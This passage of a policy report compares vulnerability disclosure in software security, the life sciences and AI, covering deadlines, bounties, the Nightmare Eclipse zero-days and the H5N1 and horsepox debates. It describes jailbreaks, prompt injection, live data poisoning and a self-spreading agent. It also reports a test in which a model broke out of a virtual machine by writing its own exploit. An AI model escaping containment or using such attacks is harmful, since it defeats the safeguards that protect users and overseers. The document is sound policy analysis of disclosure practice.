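If nobody answers the first email, the finder usually tries other addresses and then turns to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has contacts that an individual lacks. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a policy for flaws the company finds in other people's software, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer (a person who looks after open-source software) doesn't answer within 15 days. The original deadline still applies, and Anthropic publishes when it expires.

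Without that last rule, the least responsive makers would get the longest embargoes. Mindgard waited seven months for Cursor, but by the standards of software security, it could have published four months earlier.

When attackers are already using a flaw, Google and Anthropic both aim for a shorter timetable of seven days. Some attackers already know about the flaw, so further secrecy mostly keeps victims from protecting themselves. Anthropic allows another seven days if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for more time. It normally defers to maintainers on how serious a flaw is, but not when there is credible evidence of attacks.

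The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also sets a deadline for manufacturers. From 11 September 2026, they must report actively exploited flaws to the authorities within 24 hours, according to the July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter. These reports don't go straight to the public, so finders still have to make their own decision about publishing.

### What bounties changed

For a long time, people who found security flaws mostly worked for credit rather than money. Netscape offered money for bugs in its browser in 1995, but few companies copied it, and in 2009 several well-known researchers declared "no more free bugs". Microsoft resisted paying for bugs until 2013, when Katie Moussouris, then an employee, set up its first bounty programme. The company has since paid researchers large sums. *Microsoft paid $20 million to security researchers in biggest-ever bug bounty payout*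 (Endicott, 2026) attributes the record payout partly to AI tools that helped researchers find more flaws.

Under a bounty, the finder accepts the company's terms in return for money and usually permission to test, whereas plain coordinated disclosure only requires the finder to wait before publishing. The terms include a scope, which lists the products and kinds of attack that qualify. Scope limits explain why OpenAI paid Hacktron for only one of the two flaws it found and why HackerOne at first closed Mindgard's report. Many terms also give the company some control over publication, and private programmes, which admit only invited researchers, often add a non-disclosure agreement.

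A recent Microsoft case shows the bargain working fairly well. A 16-year-old who goes by Faav got administrator access to one of the company's internal analytics services, with help from an AI bot he had left working on the problem for ten days. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *How a teenage hacker became “admin” at Microsoft* that the service was connected to databases with an estimated 17.3 trillion rows. Faav looked at two single-row samples to confirm what he could reach, and says he never touched customer data. Microsoft fixed the flaw four days after his report and paid him $5,000.

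Faav also published an account, but he had agreed to terms that gave Microsoft editorial control, and the company cut some sections and figures. An outside reader cannot tell whether the cuts protected customers or spared Microsoft embarrassment.

Other finders have refused the money. In 2019 the software engineer Jonathan Leitschuh reported that a website could switch on the camera of a Mac user who had installed Zoom, the video-calling program. Zoom offered him a bounty on terms that would have kept him from publishing even after the flaw was fixed. He declined, waited out a 90-day deadline and published. He could afford to refuse, but a researcher who lives on bounties may find this much harder.

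Moussouris later worked for HackerOne and has since become a prominent critic of how companies use bounties. She argues that a bounty with a non-disclosure agreement pays researchers to keep quiet about flaws rather than to find them. She also thinks many companies launch a bounty before they have enough staff to fix the flaws they already know about, which makes them look careful while the reports pile up.

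The companies set a scope to direct researchers to the products where they most want help, and to keep strangers away from customers' data and from other firms' systems, which a company has no right to let anyone attack. They require confidentiality to protect products that are not yet on sale and to stop a participant from publishing a flaw while engineers are still working on it. The reasons for confidentiality are good ones until a fix is out, but they are much weaker afterwards, when Moussouris objects to secrecy and CISA and its partners advise against it.

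### The researcher who stopped cooperating

On 2 April 2026, someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse published a flaw in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, with working exploit code. Five more Windows flaws had followed by late May. All six were zero-days, meaning no fix existed when the flaw became public. Microsoft said it had received no details before publication.

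Attackers soon used the three flaws from April, and Microsoft's own notices confirmed the attacks, according to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more*. When the article was written, the three flaws from May had no patches, and nobody had confirmed attacks using them. Criminals might have found some of these flaws anyway, but the researcher made it unnecessary for them to search.

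Nightmare Eclipse blamed Microsoft, saying it had deleted the account he used for reporting bugs, withheld bounty payments and removed his name from at least one advisory. Nobody had verified these claims, although The Record lists similar complaints from better-known sources. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme at the security company Trend Micro that buys flaws and reports them to the software's makers, criticised Microsoft in 2024 for patching a flaw without acknowledging that the programme had reported it. Haifei Li, a researcher at the security company Check Point, said Microsoft had fixed a bug he found without telling him, and that coordination "can't be just one-sided".

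Microsoft responded in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that publishing exploit code for unpatched flaws without coordination is "never justifiable", and that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Many researchers read this as a threat to sue or prosecute a fellow researcher. GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, had already removed the researcher's account. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GitLab, a competing site, blocked the account where the same code later appeared.

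Moussouris objected to the phrase "were not responsibly disclosed" in Microsoft's statement. She said companies use it only when they want to call someone irresponsible. Microsoft itself had replaced "responsible" with "coordinated" in its policy in 2010. She added that publishing zero-days is not ideal, but researchers who tell nobody do far more damage. She said threats from companies drive researchers to stay silent.

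The threat backfired. On 29 May the researcher wrote that several others had contacted him and some had given him flaws for free, which The Stack calls a show of solidarity. iTnews' *Microsoft backs down on legal threats against 0day disclosing researchers* reports that Microsoft then said it had "no intention to pursue action" against people who conduct or publish security research. Microsoft also called its relationship with researchers "fragile". Krebs on Security (2026) reports that in early June the company had to rush out a partial fix for one of its programming tools because another researcher had chosen not to work with it and had published an exploit.

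In September the researcher identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri and said he had worked in Microsoft's security response centre in Germany. *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) reports his account that Microsoft told him in September 2024 he would lose his job because it suspected him of sharing information about a flaw with outsiders. Naceri says Microsoft never gave him details. By his account, he turned down a settlement of €55,000 plus a year's salary, sued in Cologne and mostly lost, at a cost of more than $200,000. He now says the dispute "was never about the bounties" and that he published in protest at his dismissal. Microsoft had not replied publicly when Burnel wrote.

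Naceri's case is therefore a poor test of the disclosure rules, since no deadline or bounty could have settled a dispute about a job. His conduct also fails older, more permissive standards such as RFPolicy, which let a finder publish when a company ignored a report. According to Microsoft, he had not reported these flaws. Even if Microsoft had closed his account, he could have gone through a coordinator or the Zero Day Initiative, which had been crediting him for discoveries since 2020.

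His timing made things worse for users. Microsoft releases most fixes on one day each month, and Burnel notes that Naceri almost always published within hours of that release, when the next regular fix was about a month away. By September he was also publishing exploits for products from companies that had never employed him. Arghire (2026) reports three such releases in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*. In *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit ‘SignDrop’* (2026), Arghire reports that Naceri was still publishing Windows exploits in November.

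Still, Microsoft's "never" goes too far if it covers a finder who publishes after months of unanswered messages. Deadlines work only because companies believe finders will publish unfixed flaws. The episode also shows that coordinated disclosure depends heavily on goodwill. Microsoft could remove an account, but it couldn't make a skilled and angry person report flaws privately, and its threat seems to have won him allies.

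### Too many reports

In 2026 the number of vulnerability reports became a problem. People with AI tools can now search large amounts of code with little effort, and they send what they find to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. In April Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, described "a seemingly unending deluge" of such reports on a mailing list for open-source security. Large companies were also affected. Krebs on Security reported in June that Microsoft had patched 360 browser flaws so far that month, about ten times the usual number. GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Such changes probably favour researchers with a track record and make it harder for newcomers to get their reports read carefully.

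Repairs have fallen far behind reports of flaws, as Anthropic's own searches show. The company uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software and has people check the results before it reports them. By 26 August, according to the September issue of *Policy Pulse*, it had reported 2,300 flaws and knew of patches for 421. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects and 629 known patches. In about ten weeks, it had reported about 2,800 more flaws and learned of only 208 more patches. Some of the newer reports had only just arrived, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, but these two factors are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

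Sharing the work might help. In June the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, launched Akrites, a shared response team that uses a single disclosure process for critical projects. Its roughly 20 founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models produce many of the reports.

### Can a flaw still stay secret for 90 days?

Independent discovery has always been a risk to embargoes. In 2017 several teams independently found the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws. The companies involved kept the flaws secret for about seven months, but outsiders worked out much of the secret from changes to the Linux operating system, and publication came six days early.

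AI makes rediscovery more likely, as Hacktron's AI-assisted break-in at OpenAI suggested. Stanley wrote that he was tempted to treat flaws found with AI as trivially easy for others to find, and to stop embargoing them. He also worried that AI services might train on what researchers typed in and reveal an unpublished flaw to someone else. Replying in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Dahlman (2026) thought this second risk was small because the mailing lists allow embargoes of at most 14 days and training a large model takes far longer.

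Dahlman did not want to abandon embargoes either. He distinguished a flaw found with a small model on a home computer from one that Anthropic spends tens of thousands of dollars to find. He also said that AI has reduced the cost of finding flaws more than the cost of fixing them. If every report became public immediately, maintainers would have to treat each one as an emergency, and the important repairs would take longer. The cost distinction is useful but may not last, since a search that is expensive this year could be cheap next year.

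Anthropic decided on shorter embargoes. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, argues that the 90-day window assumed slow repairs and rare rediscovery, and that neither assumption now holds. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, sets out the old and new rules side by side:

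| Situation | Reports sent before 2027 | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| No answer from the maintainer | coordinator after 30 days | coordinator after 15 days |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait between patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days |

Under the policy, maintainers who are making progress can get 14 more days, and Anthropic will agree on separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed. Anthropic also promises to include a suggested fix where it can and to agree on a pace before sending one project a large batch of findings.

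Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge whether 30 days is a better deadline than 60. The backlog is also a reason against shortening the deadline. If maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported, more flaws will probably become public before anyone has fixed them. The case for the change is strongest when the report includes a suggested fix and the maintainer only has to check and release it.

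It is also unclear how strictly Anthropic will keep to its deadlines. In mid-2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline. In November Anthropic still had overdue reports of serious flaws, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Hesitating to expose users of volunteer-maintained software is understandable, but maintainers who see one deadline slip may take the next less seriously.

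AI also weakens the case for waiting after a patch, which assumes that attackers need time to work out the flaw from the fix. *Policy Pulse* describes an August test in which the security firm Trail of Bits asked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to break out of a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer inside a computer. The model succeeded three times. In one attempt it wrote its own exploit for a publicly known bug that had no public exploit, and in another it used a repair that nobody had labelled as a security fix. Withholding the proof of concept delays an attacker with such a model less than it used to, and a silent fix may alert attackers while giving users no reason to install it quickly.

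Secrecy can also be unfair, because some defenders hear about flaws before others. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, enlisted about 50 large companies and operators of critical systems in its search for flaws. Quartz (2026) reports that in May Anthropic loosened its limits on sharing the findings, after lawmakers and others objected that smaller organisations would be at a disadvantage. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the company that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about an urgent risk. An independent researcher who publishes early can similarly argue that a small organisation outside the embargo may have no other way to learn that it is exposed.

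## How do the life sciences handle results that could be misused?

Disclosure deadlines in software security are based on the assumption that somebody can write a patch. When biologists learn how to make a virus more dangerous, there is no maker they can notify to fix it. Vaccines and drugs take years to develop, test and distribute, and an attacker could use a published method throughout that time. Many biologists therefore accept that some true and useful results should stay partly secret, and that scientists should never produce others.

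### Dual use and information hazards

Dual-use research is legitimate work that someone could also use to cause harm. That describes much of biology, so in 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, defined a smaller category called "dual-use research of concern". According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), this category covers research whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The word "directly" excludes most basic science, which an attacker could misuse only after many further steps.

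An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2011, and it is broader than dual-use research because the information need not come from an experiment. For example, companies that make DNA to order check the orders they receive, and a list of those that check badly would help an attacker. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, wants policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. MLCommons's decision not to say which AI model failed on which kind of harm has a similar effect.

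Even so, biology's official default is openness. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supports unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a "significant and near-term risk", or unless the possible harm is so great that no benefit could justify it. Few studies come close to either condition. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a review of 734 laboratory registrations at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The reviewers first flagged 1.6% as possible research of concern, but on closer inspection decided that nobody could readily use any of it to harm the public.

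### Bird flu and the redaction that nobody could run

In 2011 two teams submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. Both teams had made viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

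US officials asked NSABB to review the papers, and in December 2011 all 23 members voted to ask for redaction. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the journals should print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board mainly feared deliberate misuse. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it also worried that well-meaning scientists might repeat the work and have an accident.

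The request was not binding, but the authors and journals agreed to it. *Science*'s one condition was that the government write a plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them, and the government said it was working on one. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers to clarify what the viruses could do. At the end of March, NSABB reviewed the papers again, this time with a classified briefing and unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some corrections.

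The two sides disagreed about both the danger and the benefit. The majority thought that the mutations in the revised papers did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that health officials could watch for the mutations in wild birds, and that secrecy would damage the international cooperation that flu surveillance depends on. The minority thought that an attacker could use Fouchier's data directly. They doubted that viruses in nature would evolve the same way as those in his laboratory, and pointed out that existing surveillance could not catch a fast-spreading strain in time.

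Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp a more practical reason for the reversal. He said there was no good international way to get the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. The board's findings partly support him, because both sides called for a system for controlled access, and none existed three months after the government had promised to work on one. Without such a system, redaction would have kept the details from the health officials who were supposed to benefit.

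NIH director Francis Collins accepted the board's advice in a statement on 19 April 2012, while the Dutch government separately reviewed Fouchier's work. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* in June.

After the affair, officials began checking for dangerous research earlier. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, colleagues and reviewers have seen it and its authors have usually talked about it. A US policy of March 2012 therefore required government funders to look for dangerous work at the proposal stage, using a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental result. Epstein notes that a 2013 framework for H5N1 research went further and allowed funding only if scientists expected to be able to share the results broadly and safely. Nothing similar exists for people who test chatbots at home, because nobody sees a proposal before the test.

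### Horsepox

In March 2017 the US company Tonix Pharmaceuticals announced that it was developing a smallpox vaccine based on horsepox, a virus that scientists had considered extinct for decades. A University of Alberta team funded by Tonix had rebuilt the virus from its recorded genetic sequence. Horsepox does not make people ill. But smallpox belongs to the same family, it officially survives only in two secure laboratories, and most people today are not vaccinated against it.

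*PLOS ONE* published the horsepox paper on 19 January 2018, despite objections from biosecurity experts. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) argued that the paper made smallpox technically easier to make and that its benefits did not justify this. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker.

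Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, accepted that any method for assembling horsepox could also be used to assemble smallpox. They argued that locking up the last smallpox samples no longer keeps the disease out of reach, and that the agencies responsible need to know this. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, also called the worry about misuse valid but did not think the horsepox paper made the return of smallpox much more likely. He had been the paper's academic editor, so he was also defending his own decision.

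Jailbreakers make much the same argument when they say a public break-in exposes a safeguard that was already weak. But a warning needs less detail than a method. If Koblentz was right about the vaccine, the main public benefit was learning that a small team could do this, and the team could have reported that without publishing the full procedure, although other scientists would then have had to take more on trust. It is hard to judge how much the procedure itself would help an attacker, and *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018) uses the case to discuss the difficulty of such forecasts.

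The source of funding also mattered. The American dual-use rules were tied to US government funding, but a company had paid a Canadian university for this work. NIH grants had funded the H5N1 research, which gave officials a reason to step in.

### Repairing first, then publishing in tiers

A more recent case is much closer to software disclosure. Many companies that make DNA to order screen each request for sequences linked to dangerous organisms or toxins. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) asked whether freely available AI software could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening would miss them. They generated more than 75,000 variants and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always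 recognised*. Microsoft, where Wittmann works, says thousands got through. The team tested the variants only on computers, so nobody knows how many would work as toxins.

The team told the people who could fix the problem before it told the public. It worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to update the screening software, and the updates were in use before the paper appeared in *Science*. They greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to keep their harmful function, but they do not catch everything, and they do not cover machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory. James Diggans, a co-author, says in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that several layers of control are needed, including checks on who buys such machines. An outside expert told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, that screening will face the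 harder task of recognising harmful proteins that nobody has yet described.

The paper describes the weakness and the fix but does not include the sensitive data. The authors gave the data to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, which grants access in tiers. Researchers apply to IBBIS, explaining who they are and why they want the data, and the conditions are stricter for more dangerous material.

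*Science* asked the US government for roughly this mechanism in 2011, and some proposals for AI research now borrow it. It lets other scientists check the work, which plain redaction prevents. Its weakness is that a gatekeeper has to decide which strangers to trust. A university affiliation makes that decision easier, so independent researchers would probably find it harder to get access, however skilled they are.

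The flaw the Wittmann team found could be repaired because it was in a filter, and a fairly small number of companies could update their filters within months. No company could make a similar repair after Fouchier and Kawaoka's work, because they had discovered something about a virus itself.

### The American rules since May 2025

On 5 May 2025, the day before a revised dual-use policy from 2024 was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that instead called for a new policy within 120 days and an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Such research makes a biological agent more harmful. Universities had already prepared for the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved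 Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) said that a laboratory accident had probably caused COVID-19, a claim scientists still dispute.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, took more than a year to produce and replaces the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It drops the list of pathogens and bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research could have serious consequences for society and produces one of seven results, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. If it is unclear whether the ban covers a project, a single independent body reviews the project before any money is paid.

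The policy is much less strict about publication. It suggests that journals "could consider" stricter review for such manuscripts, and it lists advance notice to journals as a safeguard that research plans might include. It lists information hazards as a possible harm but does not define the term. Purely computational research can still be funded unless it involves a country or institution on a government list of concern, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will only monitor the use of AI in such work. A study like Wittmann's would therefore probably be allowed.

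The Chinese science magazine 科技导报 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research has drawn criticism from the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter oversight. He thinks its vague wording could make it either too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall fears that the policy will scare people away from infectious-disease research entirely. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, were to stay suspended until the new system was running.

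A separate policy of 5 November 2026 will require anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, from certified suppliers that check both orders and customers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). The policy takes full effect in October 2027. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that the Stanford biologist Drew Endy welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the standards institute NIST, which has to run much of the system, would get enough money to do it.

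### Why these rules stop at amateurs

Funders have the most power over scientists. Under the July policy, a researcher who fails to recognise and report a forbidden result can lose current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The researcher's employer can face the same penalty, so universities have a reason to set up review committees and train their staff. NIH (2026) also attaches its biosafety rules to grants, and they apply only to institutions it supports.

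Journals can refuse to publish risky papers, but they have not been consistent about it. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a study of how a toxin could get into the US milk supply, although the US health department had asked it not to. The journal argued that the public should know about the danger. Holtcamp also describes a survey of life-science journals in which only 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor seemed to think that "dual use" meant using two kinds of peer review. The survey is more than a decade old, so practice may have improved.

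An amateur can avoid all of this. The July policy defines "research institution" broadly enough to include a one-person business, but it only "strongly" encourages those without federal funding to follow its procedures. It warns that ignoring them may affect their chances of federal funding later, which doesn't matter to someone who never applies for a grant. A hobbyist also doesn't need a journal, since anyone can post a protocol on a website.

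Amateur biologists still have to buy materials, which gives suppliers some influence over them. But the November policy doesn't cover individuals or privately funded laboratories. NTI says some suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for such a law (FAI, 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*).

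An AI company is the supplier of its hosted model and can close the account of a person who jailbreaks it, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't depend on any supplier.

### What do-it-yourself biologists built instead

Amateur biologists began to organise in the late 2000s, setting up shared laboratories in several cities. Jason Bobe, who co-founded the network DIYbio.org, said that one purpose was to think through questions, including safety and regulation, that no amateur could handle alone (*Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*). Independent AI researchers are in a similar position now, though most of their codes of conduct are the work of one person or small project.

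In 2011 DIYbio.org brought members together to write a common code, first in London in May and then in San Francisco in July. *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* (2011) has ten principles, including safety, peaceful purposes, accountability and modesty ("Know you don't know everything"). *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from North American Congress* (2011) has seven, including "tinkering". Nobody has formally revised either code since, according to DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics*.

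Neither code has specific guidance on handling a dangerous result. Both include instructions to be transparent, share knowledge and data, and work safely and peacefully, but someone who has found something harmful can't always follow all of them. The codes are less useful here than those of Failure-First and Laborde, who at least try to draw a line between what to publish and what to withhold.

The practical help was probably more useful than the principles. In January 2013 DIYbio.org opened a web page where amateurs could ask a biosafety officer questions. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* describes how BioCurious, a community laboratory in Silicon Valley, requires everyone who works at its benches to take safety training, whatever their education. Its safety committee reviews any request to use an organism that isn't on an approved list, and it can change or reject the experiment. Amateurs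 who work there therefore get some of the review that university scientists would get.

According to the Wilson Center, a US research institute, amateur biologists used their codes to show a worried public that somebody was overseeing their work, and government bodies came to recognise the movement's leaders. The FBI met with community laboratories and encouraged their members to report anything suspicious. This relationship was unusual for people with roots in hacker culture, but it gave each side a contact on the other side. Bobe (2013), in *Report on Governing Amateur Biology and Codes of Ethics*, passed on a warning from the researcher Catherine Jefferson that undue limits could turn an open community into an "underground activity". Longpre raises a similar concern about AI researchers who keep quiet because they fear account bans.

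Some people did not want oversight. In her 2010 *Biopunk Manifesto*, Meredith Patterson claimed a right to do research under one's own direction. According to *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*, she accepted that researchers are responsible for what they do but rejected the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back when the risks are uncertain, as a paternalistic way to silence researchers.

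The COVID-19 pandemic tested these arrangements when volunteers rushed to design home-made tests and equipment. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* followed JOGL, the main online platform for such projects. Its leaders noticed the risks early, set up a biosafety board with outside experts and published guidelines. But the study found that these leaders were building on a decade of earlier work, much of which outside funders had paid for. Goodwill alone would probably not have been enough, and independent AI researchers have had little comparable support.

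It is hard to say how much danger the amateurs' self-regulation prevented. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* argues that outsiders overstated what amateurs could do. Even simple experiments take hands-on skill that people cannot get from reading, and most members who did advanced work were trained biologists.

### Recipe or bug?

That need for skill is one of the main differences between a pathogen recipe and a jailbreak. A scientist who publishes how to alter a virus helps only readers who have a laboratory and know how to work in it, whereas anyone can paste a published jailbreak into a chatbot. But a new virus could kill millions of people, and most jailbreaks cannot cause harm on that scale.

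Ordinary bugs in AI software should be handled like other software bugs. Cursor's maker could repair the flaw that Mindgard found, and users could protect themselves in the meantime. Biology's experience gives no reason to keep such a flaw secret after a reasonable deadline.

Whether to publish prompt injection attacks is less clear, because the underlying weakness often can't be fully fixed, and in biology that is a reason to withhold. But a company can stop its agent from reading strangers' web pages the same day it learns of an attack. Publication therefore helps the people at risk more than it would in the H5N1 case, where people can't make themselves immune to a new flu. The 2005 milk study is a closer match, because it described a weakness that the people running the system could do something about.

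A jailbreak of a hosted model most resembles the Wittmann study. In both cases, someone gets a forbidden request past a filter, a few companies control the filters, and the eventual victims may be strangers who can't protect themselves. In both, it makes sense to tell the companies first, let them update their filters, and then publish the weakness in general terms while restricting the working examples. Some AI companies already pay outsiders to report jailbreaks that get models to provide dangerous biological information.

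The model's answer needs to be treated separately from the jailbreak that produced it. If a chatbot correctly explains how to make a pathogen, a screenshot of the answer is a pathogen recipe, even after the company has blocked the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper was right to black out parts of the answer even in a private report.

The life sciences' argument for secrecy applies best to a universal jailbreak of a capable open-weight model, which is as hard to recall as a published virus sequence. Even then, the jailbreak is only as dangerous as the information it extracts that the attacker could not find elsewhere. NSABB's test of direct and near-term misuse would favour publishing a jailbreak of a weak model.

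Live data poisoning differs from these cases because the researcher releases something instead of describing it. Biologists would treat this as a matter of biosafety, meaning the prevention of accidents and escapes, and would ask about containment before they asked about publication. They would treat a self-spreading program like Rehberger's AgentHopper the same way. Its approval switch served as containment, as a sealed laboratory does in biology.

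## What do AI companies ask of outsiders who find a flaw?

AI companies ask people who find an ordinary security bug to report it privately and wait before publishing, much as other software makers do. They have no common rule for jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI pay well for the most dangerous kind but want the finder to stay silent even after a fix, and several other companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. In the protein-screening case, the Wittmann team first told the people who could fix the flaw and later gave the public a general account, a compromise that AI companies allow for only some flaws.

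### What 264 policies cover

The broadest evidence comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh. They used product lists from the market-research firm Gartner to identify 264 companies with substantial AI products, from model developers to makers of data tools. They then searched each company's website, the main bounty platforms and the wider web for instructions on reporting a flaw, and found 168 policies, some of them just an email address with a few lines of text. They also traced how the policies that mentioned AI had changed up to August 2025.

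Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reports, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The policies mentioned jailbreaks 11 times and explicitly accepted reports of them three times, which is 27% of the mentions but only about 1% of the 264 companies. They mentioned prompt injection 14 times and accepted reports of it ten times (71% of the mentions).

The policies had the highest acceptance rate for flaws they described by their effect, such as access to another customer's data. They accepted these in 29 of 32 mentions (91%). Someone whose prompt injection exposes a stranger's files should therefore probably describe the exposed files first and then the injection.

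Another 115 companies accepted reports but did not mention AI. One was Cursor, which left Mindgard waiting for seven months. Cursor had still fixed prompt injection flaws in its product, so a company that doesn't mention AI may accept AI reports. Only seven companies with a policy refused such reports outright. Tripadvisor was the first in the sample to mention AI, in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product from its bounty. The researchers could not see private programmes, so they may have undercounted the companies that accept AI reports.

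The study also compared the policies with about 320 incidents from a public database. Discriminatory, toxic or false content accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. This gap suggests that someone who gets a harmful answer from a chatbot will rarely find a programme that accepts reports of it. It doesn't prove that companies ignore the most harmful attacks, because the database relies heavily on news coverage and many of the incidents involved no attacker.

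### Where a jailbreak report can go

According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process in August 2024 for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, though Anthropic was about to test one. Anthropic and OpenAI now run continuous bounties, but only for universal jailbreaks that get a model to give dangerous biological information.

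Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires people to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants get free access to a model for testing and a set of harmful biology questions that a jailbreak has to get the model to answer. They may say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to describe any jailbreak they found, even a fixed one, or to reveal the questions or how the safeguards work. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish whatever they submit.

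OpenAI's terms are similar. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it was turning a temporary contest into a continuous private programme and doubling the top reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, though amateurs have little affiliation to list. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the earlier contest, had a non-disclosure agreement that covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

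Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks very differently. When Claude Fable 5 returned after the US government intervened, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks, and published a draft scale for grading how severe such jailbreaks are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can use the programme without signing a non-disclosure agreement. People who find a jailbreak can publish it once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies.

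Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because it was under more outside pressure, not because the risk is smaller. The timing supports them, but the subjects also differ. Anthropic argues that responsibly publishing software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. Nobody can patch people against a pathogen in the same way, so some extra secrecy about biology makes sense, though probably not as much as the bounty terms require.

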